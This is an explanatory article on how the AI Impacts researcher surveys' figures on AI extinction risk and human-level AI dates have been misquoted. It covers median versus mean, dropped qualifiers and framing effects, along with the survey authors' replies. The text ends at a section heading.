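# How the authors of AI researcher surveys have corrected misreadings of their results

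## What the surveys asked and how to read their numbers

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), published AI researchers estimate how soon machines will match human workers and how good or bad the effects will be for humanity. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the survey with outside collaborators. Katja Grace, the group's lead researcher, has led all four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

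The survey team emails invitations to researchers with recent papers at leading venues, mostly conferences. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences. For 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to every author whose address it could find, and paid respondents $50 each.

| Round | Authors invited | People contacted | Respondents | Response rate |
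|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | – | – | somewhat above the 2023 rate |
| 2022 | A random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | – | tens of thousands | not yet published | not yet published |

The 2022 and 2023 rows come from two results pages on the AI Impacts wiki, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). A respondent is anyone who answered at least one question, and the response rate is the share of people contacted who did so. The 18,459 figure includes only working addresses; another 1,607 emails bounced or failed. For 2016, Grace's *FAQ*, an October 2025 post about the survey's methods, gives only the comparison in the table.

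In the same post, AI Impacts promised the 2024 results "soon". That promise was unchanged in June 2026, and as of May 2026 the AI Impacts blog had no newer posts. So the latest published answers date from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the fullest account of them and also covers the 2022 round. It was posted as a preprint in January 2024 and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

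These surveys get a lot of attention for surveys. According to Grace, the paper on the 2016 round was the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world in 2017, and the wiki page for 2022 lists ten notable citations, five of them in the *New York Times*. When the preprint came out, the headlines were all variations on a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which also called the poll the biggest of its kind so far. The surveys' size helps, and so does asking nearly identical questions in each round, which gives reporters a trend to write about. But the surveys probably draw attention mainly because the people expressing worry work in AI. Grace writes that people had often assumed nobody in the field feared for human survival, and asking a few thousand researchers is the obvious way to check. The answer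 can also be reduced to one percentage, which is easy to repeat. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, adapted one of the ESPAI questions to compare the audience with the researchers. The audience's median fell in the 40–60% band, against 5% for the researchers. Because the researchers' percentage is so easy to repeat, it also gets misquoted, in both directions.

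### The questions about very bad outcomes

Most of the quoted percentages come from two kinds of question, and the wording of each matters.

The first kind, the "extremely bad" question, starts from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and judge what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. They then assume that HLMI will exist at some point and answer "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be" for humanity, "in the long run?" Each person divides 100% among five outcomes. The first is "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as its example. Then come a mostly good outcome, a roughly neutral one and one that is "on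 balance bad", and the last is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Extinction is only an example there. Somebody who puts 10% on the last line may be thinking of a permanent dictatorship. To find out more, AI Impacts added the extinction-or-disempowerment questions in 2022. They ask for the probability that some cause will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and they come in three variants that differ in the cause or the time limit:

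- "future AI advances", with no time limit (the general variant);
- "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", again with no time limit (the loss-of-control variant);
- "future AI advances" once more, but "within the next 100 years" (the 100-year variant, new in 2023).

These questions do not ask respondents to assume HLMI. They also deliberately do not isolate literal extinction. Grace explains that the team cared about any outcome that amounts to the end of humanity, including ones with survivors. As a result, nobody can tell from the answers how much of a respondent's 5% refers to everyone dying. Grace suspects the fraction is low, because some respondents wrote in other risks when they had the chance.

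### Median and mean

AI Impacts usually leads with the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. Half of the respondents answered at or above that value. The mean is the ordinary average. The two can differ widely on questions about catastrophe.

Suppose ten people give these answers (the numbers are invented):

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 80%

The middle two of the ten answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3%. Two people account for 120 of that total. If the most worried person moved from 80% to 99%, the mean would rise to 18.2% and the median would stay at 5%. A third useful figure is the share of people at or above some threshold. Here, four of the ten people, or 40%, gave at least 10%.

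The invented list is close to what the real answers look like. These are the published results:

| Question | Round | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| "Extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General variant | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| General variant | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control variant | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | – |
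| Loss-of-control variant | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year variant | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

For the two 2022 variants AI Impacts printed medians, and Grace and colleagues show the means only as bars in a chart.

In the "extremely bad" rows, the median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A report that gives only the median would therefore show no change between 2022 and 2023, even though the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more fell by ten percentage points. A quarter of the 2022 respondents put the chance at exactly 0%.

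In the last column, the shares for the three variants must be the respondents who gave "at least" 10%. Grace and colleagues use that wording in places but once write "greater than" 10%. The difference matters because people like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 10%. In the loss-of-control row, the share is 51% and the median is 10%. If 51% of respondents had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too.

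Each respondent's five answers to the "extremely bad" question sum to 100%, and so do the five means, apart from rounding. The medians don't have to. Those for 2022 are 10%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, which sum to 60%, because the median respondent for one outcome may not be the median respondent for another. For the same reason, subtracting one median from another can mislead, and adding the medians for the two good outcomes doesn't give the chance of a good future.

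Respondents can be both hopeful and worried. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely good" ones.

All of these figures measure opinion. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that nobody should take these predictions as a reliable guide to what will happen. A median of 5% is the middle respondent's answer in October 2023.

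### Why different people saw different questions

No respondent saw the whole survey. In 2023 practically everyone received the "extremely bad" question and then, at random, one of the three extinction-or-disempowerment variants; about half got the general variant and a quarter got each of the others. Most other questions went to somewhere between 5% and 50% of the respondents. (These smaller counts later fed a dispute over how many people had answered at all.)

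AI Impacts gives each respondent only some of the questions, partly so that the survey can cover many more topics and still take about a quarter of an hour. Because it assigns the questions at random, the people who answer any one of them are a fair sample of all the respondents.

The other reason is to find out how much the wording matters. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything else, such as seniority, home country and pessimism. If two groups then give different answers, the cause is either the wording or chance, and differences due to chance tend to shrink as the groups get larger. Asking everyone all three variants would not work as well, because people who saw them side by side would probably make their answers consistent.

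In 2022, the first time the survey asked both versions, the median answer was 10% for the loss-of-control question and 5% for the general one. The first number shouldn't be higher, because losing control of AI systems is one of the ways AI advances could end in catastrophe, and the general question covers all of them. AI Impacts offered two explanations. The difference could be noise, as the two groups had only 149 and 162 people. Or it could come from the representativeness heuristic, the habit of finding a specific, vivid story more likely than the general category it belongs to. No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both questions.

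The 2023 round repeated the pattern with groups several times larger, which makes noise a weaker explanation. But the doubled median makes the effect look bigger than it is. In the general variant 47% of people answered 10% or more, and in the loss-of-control variant 51% did. The median is the middle answer, so when few people answer between 5% and 10%, a rise from 47% to 51% is enough to move it from 5% to 10%. The means, 16.2% and 19.4%, give a better idea of the difference.

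Grace also uses the variants to draw a conclusion about all respondents, though only half of them saw the general question. If a group's median estimate of the risk within 100 years is 5%, its median for the risk over all time must be at least 5%. So all three groups' answers support a median of 5% or more on the general question.

### Framing effects, and the two dates for human-level AI

A framing effect occurs when a change in wording that should not matter changes people's answers. The most striking example in the ESPAI involves dates.

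AI Impacts asks about the arrival of human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents are asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others are asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not they are adopted. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates ought to be close together, though, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

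That is 69 years. The gap was there in 2016 (2061 and 2136) and was wider still in 2022 (2060 and 2164), so it is no accident of one sample. (The 2022 wiki page has 2059 for HLMI, which the later paper gives as 2060.)

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but they point to some differences between the questions besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, then try to think of a job that will be among the last to go. Thinking about such a job might lead them to give a later FAOL date, but the survey can't test this because everyone who got the FAOL question went through these steps first.

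A smaller effect of the same sort also influences each date. Half of the respondents name the year by which they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The other half get fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and give a probability for each. Both methods trace the same curve, but in 2023 the first group put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away.

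The published date combines both halves' answers. The team fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution, often used for waiting times) to each person's three points, averages all the curves, and takes the year in which the average reaches 50%, which is 2047. Unlike the 5% figure, this date is not the median respondent's answer, and it depends on the assumption that science continues undisrupted. The same averaged curve gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027.

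The answers on extinction look fairly steady compared with the dates. Across four wordings in 2023, the median was always 5% or 10%, although the mean ranged from 9% to 19%. The "extremely bad" question had the lowest mean, even though it appears to be the broadest and so should have had the highest. This is likely because respondents have to divide 100% among five outcomes in that question, but give a single probability in the others.

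Other surveys have found far larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite one in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of rare events such as death by lightning. They think AI researchers may be less easily swayed because of their quantitative training, but they accept that when small differences in wording change the answers a lot, even the average of thousands of replies is not an accurate guide.

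## How to recognise a misreading

Most misquotations of the ESPAI contain a genuine number. The 5%, the 58%, the 10%, 2047 and 2116 all come from the published results, so it rarely helps to check whether a figure appears somewhere in the paper. A misreading, meaning a published statement that the survey's questions and data do not support, usually attaches a real figure to the wrong question or the wrong people, or leaves out a few words that change its meaning. A check in four steps catches nearly all of them:

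1. Find the exact question, and the round. The "extremely bad" question and two of the three extinction-or-disempowerment questions all have a median of 5%.
2. Find the statistic. It may be a median, a mean, the share of people at or above a threshold, or a date from an averaged curve.
3. Find the group. The number may describe everyone who answered the question or only some of them.
4. Put the quoted sentence next to the original wording and look for the missing words.

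The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say*, a short text with a video about the 2023 round, says 48 per cent of the researchers gave a "5 per cent chance" to extinction or other "extremely bad" results. The phrase "extremely bad" shows that the figure comes from the question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In Grace and colleagues, 48% is the share who gave at least 5% among respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among everyone who answered, the share was 57.8%. The Independent probably took the 48% from the abstract, where it directly follows the share of optimists, 68.3%, which the article also reports. The article also leaves out "at least". Both errors make the respondents look less worried than they were.

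Seven errors come up again and again.

### 1. A median becomes a share of people

A median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes means that at least half of the respondents gave such outcomes a chance of 5% or more. The figure is easily misread as a headcount, with one researcher in twenty expecting disaster and the rest unconcerned. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), a blog post about the 2022 round, warns that it does not mean "about 5% of people expect extremely bad outcomes".

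The post also reports how many respondents expected extremely bad outcomes. If "expect" means putting the chance at 50% or higher, 9% did in 2022, up from 3% in 2016. Reading the result as a headcount therefore gets the number of pessimists wrong. It also hides the large group who think disaster is unlikely but far from negligible, which makes the results look more reassuring than they are.

Reporters also make the reverse mistake, giving the share of people but leaving out the probability. In Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*, nearly 58% of the researchers "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". "Agreed" is misleading, because somebody who answers 5% thinks the odds are 19 to 1 against. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* has the same problem. Taken literally, "half"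 is too low, since only a quarter of the 2022 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a zero chance. But few readers will take "believe AI could" to mean "give it more than 0%", and they can't tell whether the researchers meant 1% or 90%.

### 2. "At least" disappears

On 4 January 2024 several outlets reported that most of the 2023 respondents put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%, when 57.8% had put it at 5% or more. Business Insider's *There's only a 5% chance of AI making humans extinct* (2024) reported that almost 58% of researchers thought "the extinction threat from AI was about 5%", and Semafor reported that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance".

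Leaving out "at least" makes it look as if all of Business Insider's 58% answered 5%. In the same question, 37.8% of respondents gave at least 10%, so about two thirds of that 58% gave a figure at least twice as high as the one reported. One respondent in ten gave 25% or more. The "only" in Business Insider's headline makes the result sound even more reassuring.

An article can include the words "at least" in one place and omit them in another. *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024), from the Minnesota television station FOX 9, has them in the headline, but its text reports that almost 58% of respondents gave "a 5% chance". The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024), published the same day, kept the threshold in both the headline and the text.

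Calling a median a mean hides the respondents who gave high estimates. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* gives 5% as "the mean prediction" for extinction, and again for extinction within 100 years. Both figures are medians. The means were 16.2% and 14.4%, about three times as high. IFLScience also quoted the survey paper's sentence about respondents who gave "greater than" a 10% chance, but the data are for 10% or more. That error, which began in the survey paper, makes the respondents look slightly more worried.

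### 3. Respondents become all AI researchers

The physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for TIME, wrote that "half of AI researchers give AI at least 10% chance of causing human extinction". Later in the essay he wrote "half of all AI researchers". He linked to the 2022 results, where 48% of the 559 people who answered the "extremely bad" question, or roughly 270 people, gave that outcome at least a 10% chance.

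Rounding 48% to half is fine, but applying the figure to AI researchers in general is a problem for two reasons. Only 17% of the invited researchers took part, and the invitations went only to authors at two conferences. Expanding the list to six venues in 2023 did not settle the second problem. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the team was still leaving out the conferences on AI and ethics, such as FAccT and AIES.

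Nearly every poll report generalises from the people who replied to the whole group. Newspapers write "half of voters" when they mean half of the voters who answered the poll, and readers more or less understand this. Whether it is safe to generalise here depends on whether the researchers who did not reply think differently, and Grace and the survey's critics disagree about that. "Half of the researchers who replied" would have been accurate either way.

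Attributing a survey result to a larger group makes it sound stronger, whether the result is alarming or reassuring. Tegmark's version makes a worrying number more alarming by presenting it as the view of the whole profession. Business Insider did the same with a reassuring result when it reported that "most AI researchers" do not think the dramatic outcomes very likely.

### 4. "Or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" disappears

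IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) begins with "Phew" and then reports an average estimate of 5% for the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction". Those six words match the survey question exactly. But the question continues with "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the 5% also covers futures in which people survive but have lost control of their own affairs for good. (IT Brew's "average" is also the median again.)

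Tegmark did something similar with the "extremely bad" question, turning its one example, human extinction, into the whole category.

The surveys' own write-ups also use this shorthand. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), the first post on that round's results, described the new questions as being "about human extinction explicitly" and gave the full wording only in footnotes. In the 2023 paper, the section on these questions is titled "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" A hurried reporter could reasonably conclude that the shorter phrase was good enough.

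In the 2025 FAQ, Grace writes that for many purposes it isn't important to separate extinction from outcomes that are similarly bad for humanity. She adds that mentioning only extinction can mislead if respondents mostly had other catastrophes in mind, perhaps by more than people would expect, because "extinction" may suggest different causes from "disempowerment". A reader who imagines a machine killing everyone will look for different evidence, and want different policies, from one who imagines people gradually losing power. Leaving out the other outcomes usually makes the result more alarming, though a reader who finds literal extinction far-fetched may dismiss the number.

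The full phrase is too long for most news stories, but they can shorten it. TIME (2024) reported an "at least 5% chance" of human extinction "or similarly severe outcomes" and attributed it to "a majority of respondents", so it also avoided the previous two errors.

### 5. A guess becomes a measured risk

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens with the claim that "there's a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The 5% was the median of the researchers' individual opinions, which varied widely, but a reader could mistake it for an estimate calculated from past records, like the risk of a flood. Gizmodo also used the figure from the wrong variant of the question, since the one about humans failing to control AI had a median of 10%.

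The second paragraph of Gizmodo's article does quote the authors' caveat that such predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", but anyone who saw only the headline missed it.

Tegmark's essay makes the same mistake through an analogy. He asks readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Astronomers would get that figure by tracking the asteroid and calculating its orbit, and they could check each other's calculations, but no comparable calculation exists for AI. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he doubts most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Grace largely agrees about these limits. She suggests that people respond to the forecasts with more dedicated analysis of the dangers, which she calls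 urgent, rather than act on the exact numbers.

This error makes the number look more certain without changing it, so it can either alarm or reassure readers. Some people take the figure as an established 5% chance of the end of the world. IT Brew's writer responded to the same figure with "Phew", then wondered whether 5% was good or bad.

### 6. The narrower question stands in for the broader one

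In early 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the campaign group the Center for Humane Technology, gave a widely seen talk on AI. The first takeaway the Center lists with the recording, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that "humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI". Harris used almost the same words in the talk.

The wording points to the loss-of-control variant of the question, which had a median of 10% in 2022. The general variant, which covered every route to catastrophe, had a median of 5%. A listener who hears 10% for one route will assume that the total is at least as high, which makes the results sound more alarming than they were. In her August 2022 post, Grace called the higher figure "weirdly more".

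Quoting the answer about losing control of AI in place of the answer about AI risk in general distorts some statistics more than others. "The median researcher puts the risk at 10%" doubles the general figure, while "half give at least a 10% chance" is roughly true of both questions, with shares of 47% and 51% in the 2023 round. The Center for Humane Technology used the second form and named loss of control as the cause, so its choice of question did little damage. The larger problems are that its sentence leaves out disempowerment and attributes the respondents' views to the whole field. The choice of question becomes a plain error when a writer drops the words about control and presents 10% as the typical estimate of the risk from AI in general.

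### 7. One date for human-level AI appears without the other

The 2023 round gave two dates, 2047 for all tasks (HLMI) and 2116 for all occupations (FAOL), and headline writers tend to pick one. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* uses the earlier date, rounded to 20 years. Catacora (2024), in *AI Experts Predict 50% Chance that AI Will Automate All Human Jobs*, uses 2116. Two people who each saw only one of these headlines in January 2024 would have come away with dates nearly seventy years apart from the same survey. A reader who sees only the earlier date may think human-level AI is close, while one who sees only the later date may think it is generations away.

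Catacora's headline also changes feasibility into adoption, though the survey asked only when machines *could* do every job.

The survey reports mostly give the HLMI and FAOL dates together. The abstract of Grace (2017), the paper on the first round, has 45 years for all tasks and 120 years for all jobs in the same sentence. The exception is 2022, when AI Impacts had not yet analysed the FAOL answers and published only the HLMI date, 2059. Grace noted that leaving out FAOL biased the figure, and AI Impacts warned on the results page that it was likely to be low compared with an overall estimate. AI Impacts published the 2022 FAOL date, 2164, with the 2023 results. A writer who quoted 2059 alone in early 2023 therefore had no FAOL date to add, but could have mentioned the warning.

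The Washington Examiner, so careful about "5% or greater", went wrong here. It reported an even chance of AI outperforming humans "on all 39 tasks by 2047". The 39 tasks are separate milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a song, and each has its own forecast. The 2047 date comes from the HLMI question, which covers every task that human workers do. It can't be the date for the 39, because respondents put the hardest of them, solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, in about 2050. (That one task should come later than all tasks together is another inconsistency in the forecasts.)

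### Errors of fact and fair simplifications

Reporters have to leave things out, and a correction that demands every qualifier will look like quibbling. A reasonable test is to imagine showing the reader the full result. The report was wrong if the reader would say "that's not what I was told", but fair if they would see only a bit more detail.

Some misreadings can be recognised by checking the claim against the survey's published numbers. Reporting a median as a count of respondents always fails this check. So does "58% said 5%", because most of those 58% gave a different figure. The Independent's 48% and the Washington Examiner's 39 tasks fail it too. These errors can be corrected without arguing about emphasis.

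Whether a phrase makes one of the other five errors depends on the rest of the sentence or article. VentureBeat's headline is acceptable because the text underneath gives both dates and defines both terms. "Researchers think there's a 5% chance" is a rough but recognisable way to report a median, provided the article explains whose estimate the 5% is. Semafor used that phrase as a headline, but its article explained the figure wrongly.

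Tegmark's sentence needs more than one correction, though his percentage can stay. An accurate version might be "About half of the AI researchers who answered a question in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes from advanced AI, such as human extinction." This would still have alarmed his readers. Anyone correcting him should say so, because readers told only that the claim was "misleading" may conclude that the researchers weren't worried.

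| Error | Typical wording | Actual result | Pushes the reader towards | Error of fact or fair simplification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A median becomes a share of people | *5% of researchers expect disaster* | The middle respondent gave a 5% chance; 9% of people gave 50% or more (2022) | Reassurance | Error of fact |
| 2. "At least" disappears | *58% think there is a 5% chance* | 58% gave 5% or more; 38% gave 10% or more (2023) | Reassurance | Error of fact |
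| 3. Respondents become all AI researchers | *Half of all AI researchers* | 48% of the 559 people who answered gave 10% or more; 17% of those invited took part in the survey (2022) | Whatever the number already suggests | Fair if the text makes clear that these are survey replies; an error with "all" |
| 4. Disempowerment disappears | *A 5% chance of extinction* | The median of 5% covers extinction and similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Alarm, usually | Fair if the point is the scale of the disaster; an error if the point is that everyone dies |
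| 5. A guess becomes a measured risk | *There is a 5% chance that AI will wipe us out* | 5% is the middle of widely scattered opinions | Either | Fair if the sentence makes clear who is guessing; otherwise an error |
| 6. The narrower question replaces the broader one | *Researchers put the risk from AI at 10%* | Median of 10% for loss of control, 5% for all AI advances (2022) | Alarm | Fair if the sentence names loss of control; an error if 10% stands for the whole risk |
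| 7. One date appears without the other | *Human-level AI by 2047*, or *by 2116* | Even chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations (2023) | "Soon" with 2047, "far off" with 2116 | Fair in a headline if the text has both; an error if one date stands for the survey's whole answer |

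## Replies in posts, page edits, forums and interviews

Between August 2022 and January 2024, Katja Grace and her colleagues answered misreadings mostly on their own website, and sometimes on Twitter, on forums and in interviews. Few of these replies corrected a published claim. Most explained a result or defended the survey against criticism. The explanations may not mention any article or mistake, which makes them harder to quote as official rebuttals.

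### The summary post of August 2022

The first clarifications came out with the results. On 3 August 2022, the last day it accepted answers, AI Impacts put up a results page with a warning that the findings were preliminary and had "a higher than usual chance of inaccuracy". Grace published a summary post the next day.

In that post Grace preempted several errors that later became common. She wrote that 48% of "respondents" gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and made no claim about the whole field. She concluded from the answers to the new questions about extinction or disempowerment that people had not simply been using the worst category for ordinary disasters. She thought the median for loss of control might be higher only because different people answered that question and the middle answer was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

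In one sentence of a short bulleted list, Grace used "x-risk" (existential risk) for the loss-of-control question and "human extinction" for the general one, although both questions contain the same phrase about extinction or disempowerment. One reader commented that, before checking the wording, they had found the two medians unsurprising because existential risk is a broader category than extinction. Grace's sentence is still in the list.

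The post, a preliminary summary, has 52 trackbacks, which are automatic notices that another site has linked to it. About forty of them come from copies of four articles, three from Vox and one from Fortune. Journalists who linked to the post could have checked the accurate wording there, as could their readers, but few people follow such links. The post came before the errors, so there was no outlet to correct yet.

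### Every answer in one chart

On 8 March 2023, Grace returned to the "extremely bad" question in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* on the AI Impacts blog. She drew a thin column for each respondent, showing how they divided probability among the five outcomes, and ordered the columns by the probability given to the worst one. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, had charted the answers of 355 respondents to the first survey in the same way. The 2022 results had been published without such a chart, and Grace thanked Nathan Young for suggesting one.

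The chart shows more than the median, which was 5% in both surveys. Grace thought the most notable change since 2016 was that the share of respondents who put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 50% or more rose from 3% to 9%, or from roughly ten of 355 people to fifty of 559. The rise is too big to be chance, although a change in who chose to reply could account for some of it.

Underneath, she warned against reading the 5% as a share of the researchers, "which would be much less alarming". This was the closest the team came in these years to plainly correcting a misreading. The warning named no article that had made the mistake, so editors had no reason to correct their stories. Its audience was the blog's readers, and ten months later Business Insider and Semafor were still misreporting the same statistic.

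Grace's wording was less careful elsewhere in the post. She wrote that "nearly half of people are at ten percent or more", and described the growing pessimistic group as a share "of the population". Both phrases clearly refer to respondents in context, but could be misread if quoted alone. She also added the mean for "on balance bad" (17%) to the mean for "extremely bad" (14%) and described the total as the researchers' credence in AI making the world "markedly worse", although "on balance bad" could mean only slightly worse. For correcting a journalist, the post's sentence about the median is safer to quote than the one about this total.

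### What changed on the results page

AI Impacts later moved the 2022 results to its wiki and marked the old page as out of date. The old page still exists, so readers can check which explanations were there from the start and which were added later.

| | August 2022 version | Current wiki version |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 5% for "extremely bad" | The number alone | The number, with a note that at least half of respondents gave at least 5% |
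| Charts of every answer | None | 2022 and 2016 |
| Explanation of the narrower question's higher median | Present | Present, unchanged |
| Warning that the HLMI date is probably too early | Present | Present, unchanged |
| Number of people who answered each question | Absent | Absent |
| List of notable citations | None | Ten, without comments |

The note AI Impacts added under the medians is the edit most relevant to misquotation. It states what follows from the median, which rules out both "5% of researchers" and "most researchers said 5%". The page says it was last updated on 26 May 2023, but the AI Impacts wiki's log shows that Grace last changed it on 12 October 2023. AI Impacts therefore added the note between a few days and fourteen months after the results, and nothing links it to a particular article.

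AI Impacts wrote in August 2022 that the narrower question, about loss of control, was "necessarily less probable" yet had the higher median, and it offered noise and the representativeness heuristic as possible reasons. A critic would therefore be wrong to accuse the team of explaining the inconsistency away only after somebody noticed it.

Readers can still miss the edits because the current page's suggested citation gives the old web address. Anyone who copies it sends readers to the August 2022 version, which links to the wiki at the top but has no note under the medians. A news mirror also has a copy of the first version, which it wrongly credits to Our World in Data. That copy has no link to the wiki.

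People were using the old address to correct others by the spring of 2023. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023) preserves a note from Twitter's volunteer fact-checking programme and one participant's rating of it as helpful on 27 April. The note's author quoted the median of 5%, linked to the old page and wrote that a post had misrepresented the survey. Whether the correction was sound depends on what the post had claimed. The median refutes the claim that most researchers expect extinction, but it is consistent with the claim that about half gave at least 10%, which is also true of the same 559 answers.

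In its newsletter for April to June 2023, AI Impacts (2023) announced that Grace and Zach Stein-Perlman, who had co-written the results page, were preparing a full report on the 2022 round with more analysis and details of the method. The 2022 results page still has the sentence that the team has "not yet analyzed" the answers on full automation of labour, although the forecast date from those answers came out with the 2023 results.

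### The response rate, on Twitter and the forums

Other critics accepted the numbers but asked whether the respondents represented the field. The 2022 survey had a response rate of 17%, and its results would overstate how worried the field was if worried researchers were more likely to reply, a problem known as non-response bias.

When a forum reader raised the possibility of response bias in the 2022 results, the survey team replied that the invitation had been vague about the subject and had not mentioned risk. After the 2016 survey, the team had also compared respondents with a random set of people who had not replied and found similar demographics. In 2022 it offered most participants $50, partly in the hope that the money would matter more to them than the chance to express a view. The team said the payment had probably not changed the response rate much, so it may not have reduced any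 bias. Another team member guessed that there was a very slight bias but knew of no easy way to find out.

Grace addressed the subject in a Twitter thread in early April 2023. About three weeks later, TIME published an essay by Max Tegmark that made a claim about "half of AI researchers". In an online discussion of the essay, a reader objected that the figure was true only of the 17% who had responded. Someone else linked to Grace's thread. The objector had not known about the precautions it described, and now thought the sample more likely to be representative. The thread helped defend the survey among people who may not have followed Grace, but it also weakened a fair objection, because Tegmark had left out that the figure came from survey replies, however representative they were.

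The longest exchange took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Grace posted the main results of the 2023 round (*Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, 2024) there on 6 January. Two days earlier, the newspapers had dropped "at least" from the 58% figure, but the forum discussion was about the response rate, now 15%.

Less than four hours after the post went up, a commenter called lilly argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks and so may not have opened the survey. The commenter also questioned the cost, about $138,000 paid to participants, and suggested inviting perhaps 4,000 people at random and paying $100 to each person who replied. That would cost $120,000 if 30% replied.

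Grace answered about ten hours later. She said the invitation had not been that specific about the topic, and that she had tried offering $100 the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate". She also asked where lilly had got the impression that researchers were unconcerned, and why that source was less biased than the survey. In reply, lilly said the impression came from conversations with two computer science professors. Those conversations are much weaker evidence than 2,778 survey replies, but 15% is still not a high response rate, and lilly pointed out that the medical journal JAMA asks for rates above 60%. Grace did not answer when lilly asked whether the drop at $100 had been statistically significant.

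Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied at the same time as Grace and estimated how much uneven response rates could distort the results. Suppose 40% of respondents give at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, which is odds of 40 to 60. If such people were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the odds among all the people invited would be a third of that, or about 18%. Christiano thought a threefold difference was implausibly large. The biggest differences in response rate between demographic groups, such as academia and industry, were around 1.5 times, and a factor of 1.5 in either direction would put the true share between 30% and 50%.

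The argument is good, but it holds up better for some of the survey's numbers than for others. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, about 1.4 times as many as gave a lower chance. If they were more than 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, fewer than half of the researchers invited would have given 5% or more, and the median would fall below 5%. Christiano's own range includes ratios that high. So, as a claim about the whole field, "a substantial minority of researchers give at least 10%" is safer than "the median researcher says 5%". Christiano thought a much bigger complication was that most respondents had not thought hard about the long-run effects of AI.

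By then lilly had conceded that the replies made many reasonable points, but wished more of them had gone into the paper, which didn't mention the response rate until around page 20. The forum post has a score of 176 and Christiano's comment 119, so plenty of people saw the exchange, but mostly people who already read about AI risk. No newspaper had made the mistake lilly was worried about, so none had anything to correct.

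### Scientific American and the seniority table

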